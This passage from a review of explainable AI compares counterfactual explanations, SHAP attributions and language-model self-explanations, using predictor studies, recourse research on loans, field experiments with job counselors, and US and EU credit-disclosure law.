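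To tell persuasion from understanding, researchers need to include cases in which the AI is wrong. If an explanation helps people see why the AI made a recommendation, they should become more willing to follow good advice and less willing to follow bad advice. Cau and Spano's loan applications can test this because each had a correct decision, unlike Byrne's disease problem, in which neither programme is the right answer. In the loan study, the counterfactual group appeared to succeed at rejecting wrong recommendations. If other researchers could repeat that result with more than three applications, it would be better evidence of understanding than any number of people switching to the AI's choice.

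## Language models: tests with people and with AI predictors

A program computes a SHAP chart or a counterfactual explanation by running the model many times. Getting an explanation from a language model takes less computation, because a user can ask it why it gave an answer. The model will write a few fluent sentences, but nothing guarantees that this self-explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it describes what led to the answer. Researchers can't observe the model's reasons directly, so they test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do.

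The test is a form of counterfactual simulation. A predictor guesses how the model will answer a changed version of a question, both with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanation's score is the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The predictor can be a person, but most of these studies use a language model, which can make many thousands of guesses for little money.

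Self-explanations can mix feature attribution with causal explanation. "I predicted heart disease because of his age" is a causal statement, but the next sentence may rank other factors, and the one after that may describe what would have changed the answer. A test of self-explanations as a whole therefore can't show which form helped.

### What 28 people gained

Hong and Roth tested both human and AI predictors in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). The human predictors, 28 student volunteers who mostly used language models often, guessed how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer yes/no questions.

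In one example, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The students had to guess what it would answer if the Oscars were altered to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. The explanation mentioned the difference in shape and weight, but also that the game would damage the Oscars. A reader can't tell whether removing the first objection would change the answer.

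With explanations, the students' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Everyone guessed without explanations first, so even the small gain in accuracy may partly reflect practice.

The students did best when the changed question was close to the original, for example when a synonym replaced a word. They could usually assume that the answer would stay the same, and got at least 76% right before they saw any explanation. When the change removed a premise, as in the Oscars example, they got 36% right without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

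The students' comments suggest why explanations sometimes helped. Students did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. But a persuasive detail could mislead them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a student took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

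The AI predictors seemed to benefit far more than the students. On average, explanations raised the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker predictor, by about 31 points and the score of GPT-4.1, the stronger one, by about 15. However, the AI predictors could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the students always had to choose.

This rule inflates the AI predictors' gains. In one typical comparison, GPT-4.1 guessed on 77% of questions without explanations and 92% with them. Its guesses were right 86% of the time without explanations and 88% with them, so its overall score rose from 66% to 81% mostly because it guessed more often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its expected score would have risen from about 78% to 85%, a gain of 7 points instead of 15.

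That is still more than the students gained. GPT-4 wrote the questions in this comparison, and on a sample of such questions the students' accuracy rose from 46% to 47%.

### Eighteen models and seven subjects

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test in February, using only AI predictors. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes/no decisions about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The researchers mostly used pairs of real records that differed in one or two features, rather than inventing changes to a record. This avoids implausible cases, such as a patient whose medical details contradict each other. There were 7,000 pairs. Five language models made the predictions, and four of them were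 also among the 18.

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by between 4 and 11 percentage points. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time has less room to improve than one that is right 60% of the time, so Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82%, which cut their errors by about 35% (9.5/27.5). Across the 18 models, this normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

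It also varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the explanations of some smaller models made predictions worse. Even GPT-5.2 produced a seriously misleading explanation. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again. After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.

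Some of the average gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too often that answers would change. When the answer had stayed the same, one predictor wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% with them. Mayne and colleagues count this as a real benefit, and it was for that predictor, but people without the same tendency would not benefit from this correction. Explanations generally had the opposite effect in Hong and Roth's January study, making AI predictors less likely to repeat the model's original answer.

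### Attributions put into words

Neither study compared self-explanations with feature attributions, but Hong and Roth did in June 2026, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages and explained the answers of three small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The predictor, GPT-5-mini, had to write the answer the model would give to the second question in each pair.

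To produce the attributions, a program estimated Shapley values for each sentence in the passage and for the words in the top sentence. It then inserted the highest-scoring part into a template. For a question about who patented a steam engine in 1805, the sentence version read "The model mainly relies on" followed by the sentence about Arthur Woolf's patent. The word version named only "Arthur". The researchers compared these attributions with two kinds of rationale that the models wrote themselves, either a justification after the answer or step-by-step reasoning before it.

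The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Key word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Key sentence and key word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
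| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The justifications did much worse than the key sentences for all three models, which counts against the idea that reasons in causal form are generally more useful than attributions. Step-by-step reasoning did best, but it also tended to contain more information than the justifications, such as whether the passage answered the question at all.

The key sentence's success may have little to do with understanding the model. According to the paper's description of the method, the predictor reads the passage, but the prompts in the appendix have no place for one. If the predictor didn't see the passage, a quoted sentence supplied some of the text it needed. One of the paper's examples suggests that it didn't see the passage. Asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, the predictor without an explanation guessed 1890. The model's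 reasoning shows that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263.

The choice of sentence mattered. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the key sentence. But the sentence with the highest score is often the one that contains the answer, so it could help predict the answers of any model that reads the same passage.

The results also depended heavily on the predictor. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from Llama's key sentences fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning fell from 24.0 to 17.9. With GPT-5-mini, adding the key word to the key sentence lowered the gain for every model, even though the explanation still included the full sentence. If the gain measured only the information in an explanation, adding text shouldn't lower it, so some of these differences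 must come from how the predictor handles particular wordings.

### Information about the task or about the model

An explanation can improve predictions just by helping the predictor understand the question. Hong and Roth tested how much of the gain came from this by giving the predictor one model's step-by-step reasoning and asking it to predict a different model's answers.

| Model to predict | Gain from its own reasoning | Average gain from the other two models' reasoning |
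|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | +20.9 |
| Mistral | +18.4 | +16.9 |
| Qwen | +22.3 | +21.0 |

Between 87% and 94% of the gain remained when the reasoning came from another model. For example, in the Office of Eastern Medicine case, the model's reasoning included the fact that the passage didn't mention such an office, which led to a correct prediction that the model would give no answer. Any careful reader of the passage could have supplied the same information. Hong and Roth report this test only for step-by-step reasoning, so nobody knows how much of the gain from key sentences would remain in such a test.

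Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test in their February study. They replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The normalised gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points across the five families, and the drop was statistically reliable in each. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The gain fell even when the outside model was the stronger one.

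A model's explanations therefore contain some information about the model that the outside explanations lack. Part of this advantage might come from hidden reasoning that a model writes before its answer and can consult when it explains itself. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write hidden reasoning, also had an advantage. The advantage is small in practice. For the GPT-5 models, it amounts to roughly one more correct prediction in every 100, and outside explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

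The outside models in that test had explained their own answers and had not studied the model whose behaviour the predictors were guessing. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) let the outside model learn from the other model's behaviour. They collected about 24,000 examples of changes to prompts, with a record of whether each change had affected a particular model's behaviour. They trained that model and a different model on the same examples, then tested both on new examples. They did this for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in both cases the outside model predicted the model's behaviour as well as the model predicted its own.

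The two findings are compatible. A model's explanation can reflect tendencies that other models don't share, such as giving unusual weight to a patient's age, and an outsider can learn those tendencies from enough examples. A model's advantage in explaining itself doesn't show that it can observe its own decision as it happens. But Karvonen and colleagues tested only two small models, and they note that an advantage might appear with more training data.

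### When models write their own counterfactuals

A language model can also write its own counterfactual explanations. Suppose one has refused a loan to the woman who earns £30,000 and owes £15,000. It might write "If you had owed nothing, I would have approved your loan", which is probably true but gives her almost no information about the limit. Saying that it would have approved the loan if she had owed £14,500 sounds more useful, but may be false.

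In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to make one of these two mistakes. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The models predicted people's incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could ask a model about all of them and find exactly where its answer changed. Then they asked the model to alter each case so that its answer would change, and checked the altered case in a new conversation.

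When the instructions didn't mention the size of the change, the models nearly always reversed their answers, but they changed far more than they needed to. All of o3's counterfactuals reversed its answer, but on average they went further than the smallest change that would have done so, by 16% of the largest possible distance for income, 42% for houses and 50% for heart disease. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house allowed (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases.

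When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of counterfactuals that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest successful change only 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

The researchers looked for the cause of these failures. When they reworded Llama 3.3's income task 50 times, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time, so random variation in the answers was not the main problem. The reasoning models could pick the nearest of four cases at least 98% of the time, so arithmetic was not their main problem either. But in 30 examples of reasoning by a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the altered case, and it often wrote as if the decision belonged to some other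 system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Wachter and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it runs the model on each altered case. A user who can rerun a language model can check its counterfactuals the same way. Without that check, "if you had owed £10,000" is only the model's prediction of its own behavior, although it looks just like the result of a search.

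Training can improve such guesses. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a proposed change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. Both became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that was given the same conversation. But the models only had to judge a change they were given, which is easier than finding the change that matters.

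### Trained explanations that misled the strongest predictors

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two models to explain their behaviour in their own words. They started with real conversations in which a model had done something unexpected. In one, Gemma 3 got a short piece of code that picks a random number wrong. It gave the range as 2 to 9, when the code gives a number from 2 to 11. An AI investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, but in only one after the investigator changed them to "a" and "b".

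The investigators wrote up thousands of such cases, listing the causes of each behaviour and the experiments that supported them. Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write similar reports about themselves. The explanations therefore contained many specific counterfactual claims, such as how often the model would make the mistake if the names were different.

Five predictors then judged whether various changes would affect the model's behaviour. They ranged from Gemma 3 12B, a small model, to Claude Opus 4.8. The predictors were no more accurate with explanations from the models before training than with the conversation alone. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate.

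Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The stronger predictors could already judge many cases well from the conversation, so an explanation had less room to improve their predictions and more room to worsen them if they believed it. They were also better at working out what a false claim implied. Specificity makes a correct counterfactual the most useful kind of explanation, but it also means that a wrong one can do the most damage.

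The cases were very different from those in Mayne and colleagues' February study, which may explain why the results appear to conflict. A decision about heart disease depends on a short list of familiar features, and any sensible account of them is likely to be roughly right. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour because it was surprising, and the conversations were often long. In one example, a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning had to pick two television shows from a list of 14. Its reasoning cited the popularity of *Phineas and Ferb*, but the main cause of the choice was the show's position in the list. The model chose it 30 times out of 30 when it came first and only four times when it came last.

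The researchers also gave the predictors three tools that describe a network's internal activity, and none improved their accuracy. One tool's output usually mentioned both the feature that a change would affect and the behaviour in question. But when the change did matter, the output stated less than 1% of the time that the feature caused the behaviour. The predictor had to guess which of many active features made the difference, much as a person does with a list of important inputs.

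### What AI predictors can show about people

AI predictors are good at detecting whether an explanation contains usable information. With 7,000 pairs and five predictors, Mayne and colleagues could measure differences too small to detect in an experiment with 28 people. If an explanation doesn't help any of several capable predictors, a designer has good reason to improve it before recruiting people to test it.

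An explanation that helps an AI predictor may not help people, so tests with AI predictors are much weaker evidence than tests with people. For example, LIME explanations helped Chen and colleagues' simple programs much more than they helped people. Language models can read long explanations without getting tired, and they may share associations with the model they are predicting because they learned from similar text.

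The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. In the February study, explanations added 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors and about 5 for the two stronger ones. In the August study, explanations helped some predictors and harmed others. Nobody has shown which of these predictors most resembles a person, and the answer probably depends on the person and the subject. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable. Mayne and colleagues' five predictors gave broadly the same ranking of models by how helpful their explanations were, though the size of the benefit varied.

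The only direct comparison between people and AI predictors in these studies isn't encouraging for using AI as a stand-in for people. In Hong and Roth's January study, the AI predictor and the students made the same yes/no prediction about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. AI predictors could still be useful if they disagreed with people on individual questions but benefited from the same explanations. The study provides little evidence of this, since explanations helped the AI predictors a great deal and the students very little.

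A mental model is also something a person keeps, but an AI predictor in these tests has the explanation in front of it when it guesses. People in *CoAX* could likewise read the answer off a bar chart, but they did no better than others on the forest task once the chart was gone. Hong and Roth's June study includes a test closer to lasting learning. They trained a small model to imitate another model's answers, with or without that model's explanations, then tested it on new questions without explanations. Training on the key sentences, which had helped GPT-5-mini so much, changed the small model's accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Training on step-by-step reasoning added 15 points for Llama and 3 for Mistral.

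The clearest effect on the students was on their confidence, which rose by more than a point on a five-point scale while their predictions barely improved. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this. Researchers who want to use AI predictors in place of people could first give both the same questions, require both to guess, and check whether the same explanations help both. They would still need people to find out whether an explanation makes readers overconfident.

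## When an explanation of the model is taken as an explanation of the world

Most experiments so far tested whether people could predict a model or decide well with its help. But someone refused a loan usually wants to know what to do next. She needs to know both how the model works and how her actions will affect the rest of her finances. Most counterfactual explanations and feature attributions cover only the model. Wachter and colleagues accepted this from the start, writing that counterfactual statements describe only what the system believes and that its beliefs "need not reflect reality", but people reading an explanation may not notice this limit.

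### A salary of $100,000 or $85,000

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use an example to show why a true counterfactual can be poor advice on how to change a decision. A bank adds an applicant's salary to five times her savings, and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. One applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. Her total is $200,000, so the bank refuses her. It would approve her if her salary were $100,000 or her savings were $30,000, with the other figure unchanged.

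But people who earn more usually save more. Karimi and colleagues assume that

savings = 0.3 × salary + u

where u again stands for everything else. Each extra dollar of salary then adds $1 to her total directly and another $1.50 through her savings (5 × 0.3), or $2.50 altogether. She is $25,000 short, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. On $85,000 she would have savings of $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly 225,000. The counterfactual explanation overstated the raise she needed by $15,000. To end up with the figures it describes, she would have to get a raise of $25,000 and spend all of it.

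Advice can also fall short. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, and her savings drop by 10 cents for every extra dollar she earns. On $100,000 she would have $22,500 saved and a total of $212,500, and the bank would refuse her again. In a similar farming example from Karimi and colleagues, a model predicts that a rice field will yield more at a higher altitude. But the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so a team that moves uphill may gain nothing.

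They proved that acting on a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the inputs it describes only if none of the model's other inputs depends on the ones the person changes. In the loan example, savings depend on salary but not the reverse, so raising savings to $30,000 meets this condition and raising salary doesn't.

Their alternative is to search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest set of inputs:

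min over A: cost(A), such that h(F_A(F⁻¹(x))) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the person's current situation and h is the bank's model. As in the earlier causal-model explanation, F⁻¹ computes background factors such as u, and F_A recomputes the inputs after the action A.

Karimi and colleagues tried this on German credit records. The model rated one applicant, a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, as a risk. The usual method's advice was to wait six years, while theirs was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which by their measure took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, the usual advice took on average 39% more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65% more with another.

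These savings come partly from the design of the comparison, because the researchers used the same causal equations to choose the actions and to calculate their effects. They decided for themselves which features affect which, then estimated the equations from the data. Nobody carried out the recommended actions. The method also needs every equation and assumes no important common cause is missing.

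If the equations are wrong, causal advice can be riskier than non-causal advice. An applicant who raises her salary to $85,000 but saves none of the raise will have a total of $210,000, and the bank will refuse her. At $100,000, the bank would have approved her whether or not she saved any of the raise. The causal target was lower only because it relied on a prediction that she would save part of the raise, and she may be better placed than the bank to predict that.

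Even if the equations are correct, this isn't advice on how to become a safer borrower, because the equations relate salary to savings but don't relate either one to repayment. Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as one way to raise a bank balance, but that loan would have the same drawback as the brother's private loan in the earlier example.

### What a lender would have to know

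A lender that wants to give useful advice also has to guess which actions are open to the applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examine the assumptions behind such advice. Their main example is a bank that considers income and length of employment. It tells a man that it would have approved him if he had earned $5,000 more, so he moves to a better-paid job. His income rises, but his length of employment drops to zero, and the bank may refuse him again. If he had waited for a raise in his old job, both figures would have gone up and he would have needed less than the extra $5,000. The bank didn't mention length of employment in its explanation, so he had no reason to think that changing jobs could hurt him.

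The choice of which change to recommend also depends on how distance is measured, and that measure usually comes from the lender's own data. One lender might treat a year in the same job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another as equivalent to $10,000, so the two could give the same man different advice. Neither figure measures how hard either change would be for him. Karimi and colleagues' estimates of effort have this weakness too, because they divide each change by the feature's range. By that measure, saving an extra $5,000 takes about twice as much effort as getting a $10,000 raise, which many people would dispute.

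An applicant has other goals besides the loan, and someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in the old one just to build up length of employment. The bank may also retrain its model while an applicant is following the advice. Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat the explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change still gets the loan. A model can also favour people who have been in a job for two to four years over those who have stayed five or more, so an applicant who stays longer than recommended may end up with a lower score than she started with.

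Lenders also choose an interest rate when they approve a loan. A borrower might follow an explanation and end up with an expensive loan, when a cheaper one required quite different changes. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could pick the explanation that earns it the most, and the applicant would have no way of knowing.

These problems have no easy solution. To tailor its advice, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which few people would want to share. It could instead give her many explanations or let her try out changes, but this would gradually reveal the model, which lenders regard as a trade secret. In Karimi and colleagues' example, the most useful explanation would be the rule itself. An applicant who knew that the bank adds her salary to five times her savings could combine the rule with what she knows about her own spending, and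 nobody would need a causal model of her life. But real credit models are rarely short enough to give to applicants.

### Attributions and the copied input

The same problem arises in feature attributions when two inputs are related, but it is harder to see because a bar chart contains no recommendation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Input 2 always equals input 1, and the model's output is just input 1. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above its average, so the Shapley values have to divide that 1/2 between the inputs.

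Observational SHAP fills in a missing input based on the known one. If it adds input 2 first, input 1 must also be 1, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1 and input 1 then adds nothing. In the other order, input 1 adds 1/2 and input 2 adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each input 1/4, although the model ignores input 2. With interventional SHAP, setting input 2 to 1 leaves input 1 at its average, so the output doesn't change. Input 2 therefore gets 0 and input 1 gets the full 1/2.

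Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional answer is right because the numbers fed into a program cause its output, so we don't need to know how those numbers are related outside the computer. This argument is hard to dispute when the goal is to explain the model.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) objects that interventional SHAP leaves out much of what people mean by a cause. Suppose a model predicts bicycle hire from the temperature and ignores the season. Interventional SHAP gives the season no credit, although the season largely determines the temperature. It also gives the same explanation for a 13°C day in autumn as for one in winter, even though the first is cool for the time of year and the second is warm.

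They propose averaging the model's output over what would happen if someone set the known features in the world:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here S is the set of features added so far, and "do" means that setting them also changes whatever they cause. A feature can then get credit for both its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through other features. Interventional SHAP includes only the direct effects.

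For the copied input, the result depends on which input is the original. The table assumes that input 1 produces input 2 and gives their values in that order.

| What the model uses | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, the original | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 0 |
| Input 2, the copy | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

When one input is a copy of another, observational SHAP can't distinguish a model that uses the original from one that uses the copy. Interventional SHAP shows which input the model uses. Causal SHAP gives the original some credit even when the model uses only the copy, because changing the original would change the copy.

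The choice changes the figures for the woman who earns £30,000 and owes £15,000. In her SHAP chart, income accounted for 18 points and debt for 8. Suppose, as in the earlier causal-model explanation, that income affects debt and people on £30,000 typically owe £18,000. Setting her income first raises the expected ratio from 24% to 60%, and her lower-than-typical debt then brings it down to 50%. If her debt is set first, the figures are 6 for debt and 20 for income, as before. Averaging the two orders gives 28 points for income and −2 for debt. Of the 28 points for income, 18 are direct and 10 come through debt.

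So her debt counts against her in one chart and slightly in her favour in the other. Both charts are right, because she owes more than the average applicant but less than most people on her income. But someone who saw only the causal chart might conclude that her debt wasn't the problem, even though the bank would have approved her if she had owed £10,000. Causal knowledge brings an attribution closer to an account of the world, but here it makes the chart a worse guide to what the model would do if she paid off some of her debt.

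Causal Shapley values also depend on a causal graph that researchers can't get from the data. Heskes and colleagues describe four causal structures that would all produce the same records. For example, obesity and sleep apnoea might cause each other or share a genetic cause, and the same patient would get different scores depending on which the researcher assumed. A variant that always adds causes before their effects would give the loan applicant 36 points for income and −10 for debt. Heskes and colleagues suggest that the best version depends on the context. They support their approach with psychological theories of how people assign credit to causes, but those theories don't establish what a reader would understand from the finished chart.

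### An office plant and a higher salary

People sometimes treat an explanation of a model as advice about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions?* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) demonstrated this in two experiments with 364 people from the UK and Ireland. Participants considered nine features when advising an imaginary friend who wanted a higher salary. Some were plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree. Others were more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse, and a few were probably unrelated to it, such as owning an office plant.

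The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. One group of 30 heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also read a counterfactual for each feature, such as that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each feature to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

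People who had read counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups, but their ratings of how well the features predict salary were not reliably higher than those of people who knew only the AI's prediction. The counterfactuals made people readier to suggest buying an office plant, not just more convinced that plants and high salaries go together. The effect was small overall, and it was not reliable for the degree or the choice between public and private sector, which people tended to recommend anyway.

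The second experiment repeated the comparison with 271 people, half of whom also read a note. For those who saw counterfactuals, the note explained that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes a higher salary. People who saw counterfactuals without the note again made stronger recommendations. Those who read the note recommended the changes about as strongly as people who saw only the prediction. But this time, people who saw only the prediction were also somewhat readier to recommend the changes than people who had heard nothing about AI, so part of the mistake seems to arise without any explanation.

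Neither experiment had a group that saw feature attributions or causal statements. An attribution chart with a long bar beside "office plant" might have misled people just as much, so the results don't show that counterfactuals are more misleading than attributions. The groups also differed in what they knew. The researchers told the prediction group that the importance of each feature was unknown, while the counterfactual group learned that changing any one feature would reverse the prediction.

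The warning may also have worked unusually well. Participants saw it on a page of its own and again before the questions, and they could more or less tell from it which answer the researchers considered correct. A warning near the bottom of a bank's letter might have much less effect.

### Job counselors who disagreed with a feature

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on attributions at a public employment service in the European Union, which ran from October 2019 to June 2020. As part of their normal work, counselors judged whether each person who registered as unemployed had a low, medium or high risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. A machine-learning model assessed the risk first, and the counselor could keep or change its assessment.

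The researchers randomly assigned six job centres to two conditions. In three centres, 77 counselors saw the model's assessment and its risk score. In the other three, 79 counselors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important. In December 2021, the researchers collected records of who had stayed unemployed.

They suspected that an explanation would do harm when it contradicted what counselors already believed. To find such a contradiction, they looked at which features were associated with high risk ratings from the model and which were associated with counselors changing the ratings. College education stood out because the model tended to rate graduates as a higher risk, while counselors tended to lower those ratings.

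The main analysis covered 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. When college education was not among the six features, counselors with explanations were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without. When it was included, the gap widened by 10.4 points. Most of the extra loss in accuracy occurred in cases where counselors overruled the model. They were less confident in those decisions, and more confident when they saw college education on the list but kept the model's rating.

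*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, found that counselors became more confident when the list contained features they relied on themselves. The explanations raised their confidence by 0.28 points more, on a five-point scale, when the list contained at least four such features than when it contained none. Such agreement is poor evidence that an assessment is right, since the counselors' own beliefs may be wrong.

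Wan and colleagues think SHAP makes it easy to confuse the model with the world. If the list includes "aged over 56", this feature raised the model's estimate of the risk, but a counselor could easily conclude that being over 56 keeps people out of work. On this reading, the counselors made the same mistake as Tešić and Hahn's participants, but with the opposite result. Participants who read that an office plant would change the prediction became more willing to recommend one, whereas counselors who read that a degree raised the risk found this implausible and rejected a prediction that was often correct. A degree can raise the model's estimate without causing unemployment, for example if the graduates who register at a job centre are an unusual group.

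This account is plausible, but the researchers inferred the counselors' beliefs from their decisions instead of asking them what they thought the lists meant. The counselors may have understood that SHAP described the model and concluded that the model was bad.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. With only three centres in each condition, something particular to one centre could account for part of the difference, and the reported margins of error may be too narrow. Comparing cases that have college education on the list with cases that don't removes any difference that affects all of a centre's cases equally, but not a difference in how graduates fared locally. The pandemic also began during the experiment and may have changed graduates' chances of finding work. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that in other circumstances counselors might have information that isn't available to the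 model, and that overruling it would then improve their decisions.

No centre received counterfactuals, so this study, like Tešić and Hahn's, can't rank the two kinds of explanation. It does show that adding feature attributions to a prediction can make decisions worse in real work.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons or how to ask for them. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

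Such a notice resembles a short feature attribution more than a counterfactual explanation. Barocas and colleagues quote two methods from the official commentary for finding the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. Neither method tests what would have changed the decision, so the reasons can differ from those in a counterfactual, as they did in the SHAP chart for the woman who owes £15,000.

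Barocas and colleagues see a case for each approach. A counterfactual is more useful to someone who plans to apply again. But a program that searches for easy changes may leave out a feature she can't change, even if it contributed most to her rejection. She could then believe that she had control over the outcome. A list of principal reasons is more likely to reveal that she has grounds for a complaint, which matters because the Act prohibits discrimination.

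The rule applies to machine learning as it does to any other method. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said so in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A lender could not excuse itself by saying that its model was too complex to understand. If it used a method that approximates the model, as LIME does, it had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's library entry for it.

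The withdrawal removed the guidance but left the regulation in place. The Bureau made large changes to Regulation B in April 2026, but the core changes listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern other matters, such as whether a policy can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. In July, ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) still told banks that they must give the specific principal reasons.

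In the journal's example, a bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good credit score and a steady income, because it couldn't establish that the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give the reason as "insufficient income". The journal advised against this, because the income was sufficient and the regulation requires the actual reason. An applicant who believed the proposed wording might have spent a year trying to earn more, which would not have addressed the bank's concern.

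From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Seeing the data will help people find mistakes in their records, but it won't by itself show them how the model combined the figures.

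### A phone contract for €10 a month

European law comes closer to requiring counterfactuals. In the leading case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract for €10 a month based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to do. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough.

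A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. So that CK could check the answers, the expert also wanted the firm to list the scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

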